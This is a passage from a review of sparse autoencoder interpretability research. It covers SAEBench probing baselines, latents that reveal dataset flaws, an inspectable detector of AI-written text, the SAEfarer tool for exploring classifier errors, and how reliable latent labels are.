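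Many papers on new SAE designs report sparse probing scores from *SAEBench*, which are based on probes with one, two or five latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for which these probes all did much better than probes on the same number of individual dimensions of the raw activation, which scored 0.65 with one layer of Gemma 2 2B. This baseline is easy to beat because a property is usually spread over many of those dimensions. The test can show whether a few latents line up with a property, but not whether an SAE improves on a full dense probe.

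The original benchmark also separates SAE designs poorly. Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated that two single-latent scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. For comparison, a trained SAE scored only 0.014 higher than one with a soft-frozen decoder in one of Korznikov and colleagues' single-latent tests. On a version of the benchmark based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, a difference of 0.004 is enough. Progress on this steadier test has been slow. A new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat the available alternatives on the original benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks.

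Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes for spam and dishonest answers in a harder case of scarce data, with one to ten positive examples. Some of the probes used the same Goodfire SAE as Jiang and colleagues. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with balanced training sets. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam emails from the few real ones. SAE probes kept improving even with 20 times as many examples, while probes based on similarity to the average spam email got much worse. So the choice of training data can matter as much as the choice between latents and activations.

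### Finding flaws in labelled data

Latents have been more clearly useful for checking what a classifier has learned. While training their probes for harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could get a high score by checking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data before the main comparison. The correction also helped the dense probe, which would probably have learned the same shortcut, so the published comparison slightly understates the value of the SAE.

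Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw using a punctuation latent that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found punctuation among the tokens it scored highest. The SAE is more convenient than the probe if someone has already labelled its latents.

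Another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a collection of sentences that people have marked as acceptable or not. Many of the sentences where its classification differed from the official label did look ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the official label on 25%. On these sentences, the latent's classifications matched the majority vote more often than logistic regression's did.

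That comparison makes the latent look better than it is. With only two possible answers, a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence exactly when it disagrees with the label, so a coin toss would score 50% and a probe that reproduced the official labels perfectly would score 0%. Across all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate. The latent still gave the researchers a good reason to reread the data, and it is further evidence that SAEs can represent grammar.

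### A detector of AI-written text

A classifier's readability matters most when its decisions affect someone, such as a student accused of submitting an AI-written essay. Dugan and colleagues set out to build a detector of AI-written text that an outsider could inspect. It uses the same max-pooled latents of Gemma 2 2B, about 65,000 in all. A language model wrote a label for each latent, then used that label to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other documents. The researchers kept only the latents whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation of at least 0.7, then trained an L1-penalized logistic regression on them.

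The training data was about 610,000 English documents, written by people and by 41 language models, from a competition at the COLING conference. The researchers compared the public Gemma Scope SAEs with versions they trained further on these documents. They also fine-tuned Gemma as a detector and adapted SAEs to the fine-tuned model. The table gives the AUC on documents from the same collection and on two sets from other sources.

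| Detector | Same collection | COLING test set | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, ready-made | 0.758 | 0.867 | 0.850 |
| ReMoDetect, ready-made | 0.765 | 0.916 | 0.732 |
| SpecDetect, ready-made | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.916 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Public SAEs, all latents | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Public SAEs, readable latents only | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Adapted SAEs, readable latents only | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
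| SAEs of fine-tuned Gemma, readable latents only | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

Fine-tuning was best on familiar documents, and the SAEs of the original Gemma were generally better on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful intent, but their baseline was a linear probe on unchanged activations, while Dugan and colleagues compared their latents with a fully fine-tuned model, ready-made detectors and counts of stylistic features. Fine-tuning may have fitted Gemma too closely to the training documents. A linear probe on the pooled activations of the original Gemma would have been the most informative baseline, because it might generalise as well as the latents do.

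The unfamiliar sets also share some kinds of text with the training data, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. On RAID, the SAEs of the original Gemma did better on text from language models whose output was in the training data than on text from new models.

With the public SAEs, dropping the poorly labelled latents to improve readability lowered the AUC on the COLING test set from 0.942 to 0.882. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the share of AI texts detected fell from 82% to 61%. Doing the same with the adapted SAEs hardly changed the AUC. Training an SAE on the kind of text it will analyse may therefore be the better way to get latents that are both readable and useful.

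### Which latents carry the decision

The clearest examples come from a second test, on reviews of scientific papers. These are some of the most influential latents in the version with a fine-tuned Gemma, and the number of reviews in which each one fired:

| Label | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
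| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" when giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "See" as a pointer to another passage | 42,744 | 755 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop or similar | 45,779 | 30 |

Human and AI reviews discuss the same kind of paper, so subject matter cannot separate them, and the latents that do concern wording and layout. On the more varied COLING documents, the top latents of the public SAEs concerned subject or source, such as HTML code and software licences. The same dictionary can therefore support classification by style or by topic, depending on how the classes differ in the training data. A detector that treats HTML as a sign of human or AI authorship could fail badly on a new collection, and the latents' labels help people notice this risk.

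Such a latent may or may not be a fair reason to flag someone's work. Kantamneni and colleagues treated punctuation as a flaw in the data. Dugan and colleagues reply that a formatting habit can be good evidence if a model keeps it across contexts, and that a detector's operators should be able to judge each case.

### Looking for a classifier's mistakes

Latents can also help people find patterns in an existing classifier's errors. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, an interactive tool for this. Their example is a classifier that sorts news articles into world, sport, business, and science and technology. They trained an SAE with 6,144 latents on the classifier's own activations rather than those of a separate reader model.

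The user picks a type of error, such as technology stories that the classifier labeled as business. For each latent, the tool calculates what share of the articles that activate it have this error. If 5% of all articles had the error, but 30% of those that activate a latent for company takeovers did, takeovers would be worth investigating as a possible cause. The tool also shows how often each latent fires, because a latent that fires in only two articles can easily reach 100%. A high share is only a correlation, so testing whether takeovers cause the errors would require changing the articles or the latent and checking whether the classifier's label changes.

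Five PhD students who worked on interpretability tried the tool for half an hour each. They generally liked the rankings but found some latents hard to understand. When they typed in their own text to test an idea about a latent, the latent did not always activate as they expected. One student said that the quality of the SAEs would limit the tool. The pilot did not measure whether the students found real problems in the classifier, or whether they would have found them faster by reading misclassified articles.

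### Does a readable latent explain the decision?

With a logistic regression on latents, each latent's contribution to a document's score *s* can be calculated exactly. A latent with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the score, which multiplies the odds of the "AI" verdict by about 7.4. But people rely on the latent's label to interpret that contribution, and the label can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

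Dugan and colleagues say labels tend to be too broad. Their example is a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the labelling model will probably write just "Tom", and that label will get a perfect score when tested. In an informal check, about half of the labels they examined matched their latents almost perfectly, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

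The bracket latent in the table is a likely case. It probably detects something narrower than a full stop after a closing bracket, because that pattern is unlikely to appear in only 30 of the many thousands of AI reviews. A reviewer who had used such brackets and was flagged anyway would be right to be puzzled by the explanation.

A bad label can also make a good latent look suspicious. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who removed every latent with an irrelevant label would have discarded it.

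To test the labels more directly, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one labelled property at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with the latent's calculated contribution. For the readable latents, the correlation was about 0.8 on paper reviews but only 0.4 to 0.6 on the COLING documents. It was lower on COLING partly because many of the latents there detect ordinary punctuation, which a rewrite can rarely avoid.

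With the public SAEs, about 107 readable latents contributed to the classification of a typical COLING document, so a short list of the top latents leaves out most of the calculation. The latents also explain only how the logistic regression classifies text, and Gemma itself may not use the same ones.

The passages that activated a latent are safer evidence than the latent's label for someone checking a classifier's decision. Dugan and colleagues' interface highlights these passages in the document. SAEfarer shows short snippets, and its users asked for the full articles, partly because they could not tell from a snippet whether the classifier had made a mistake or the official label was wrong.
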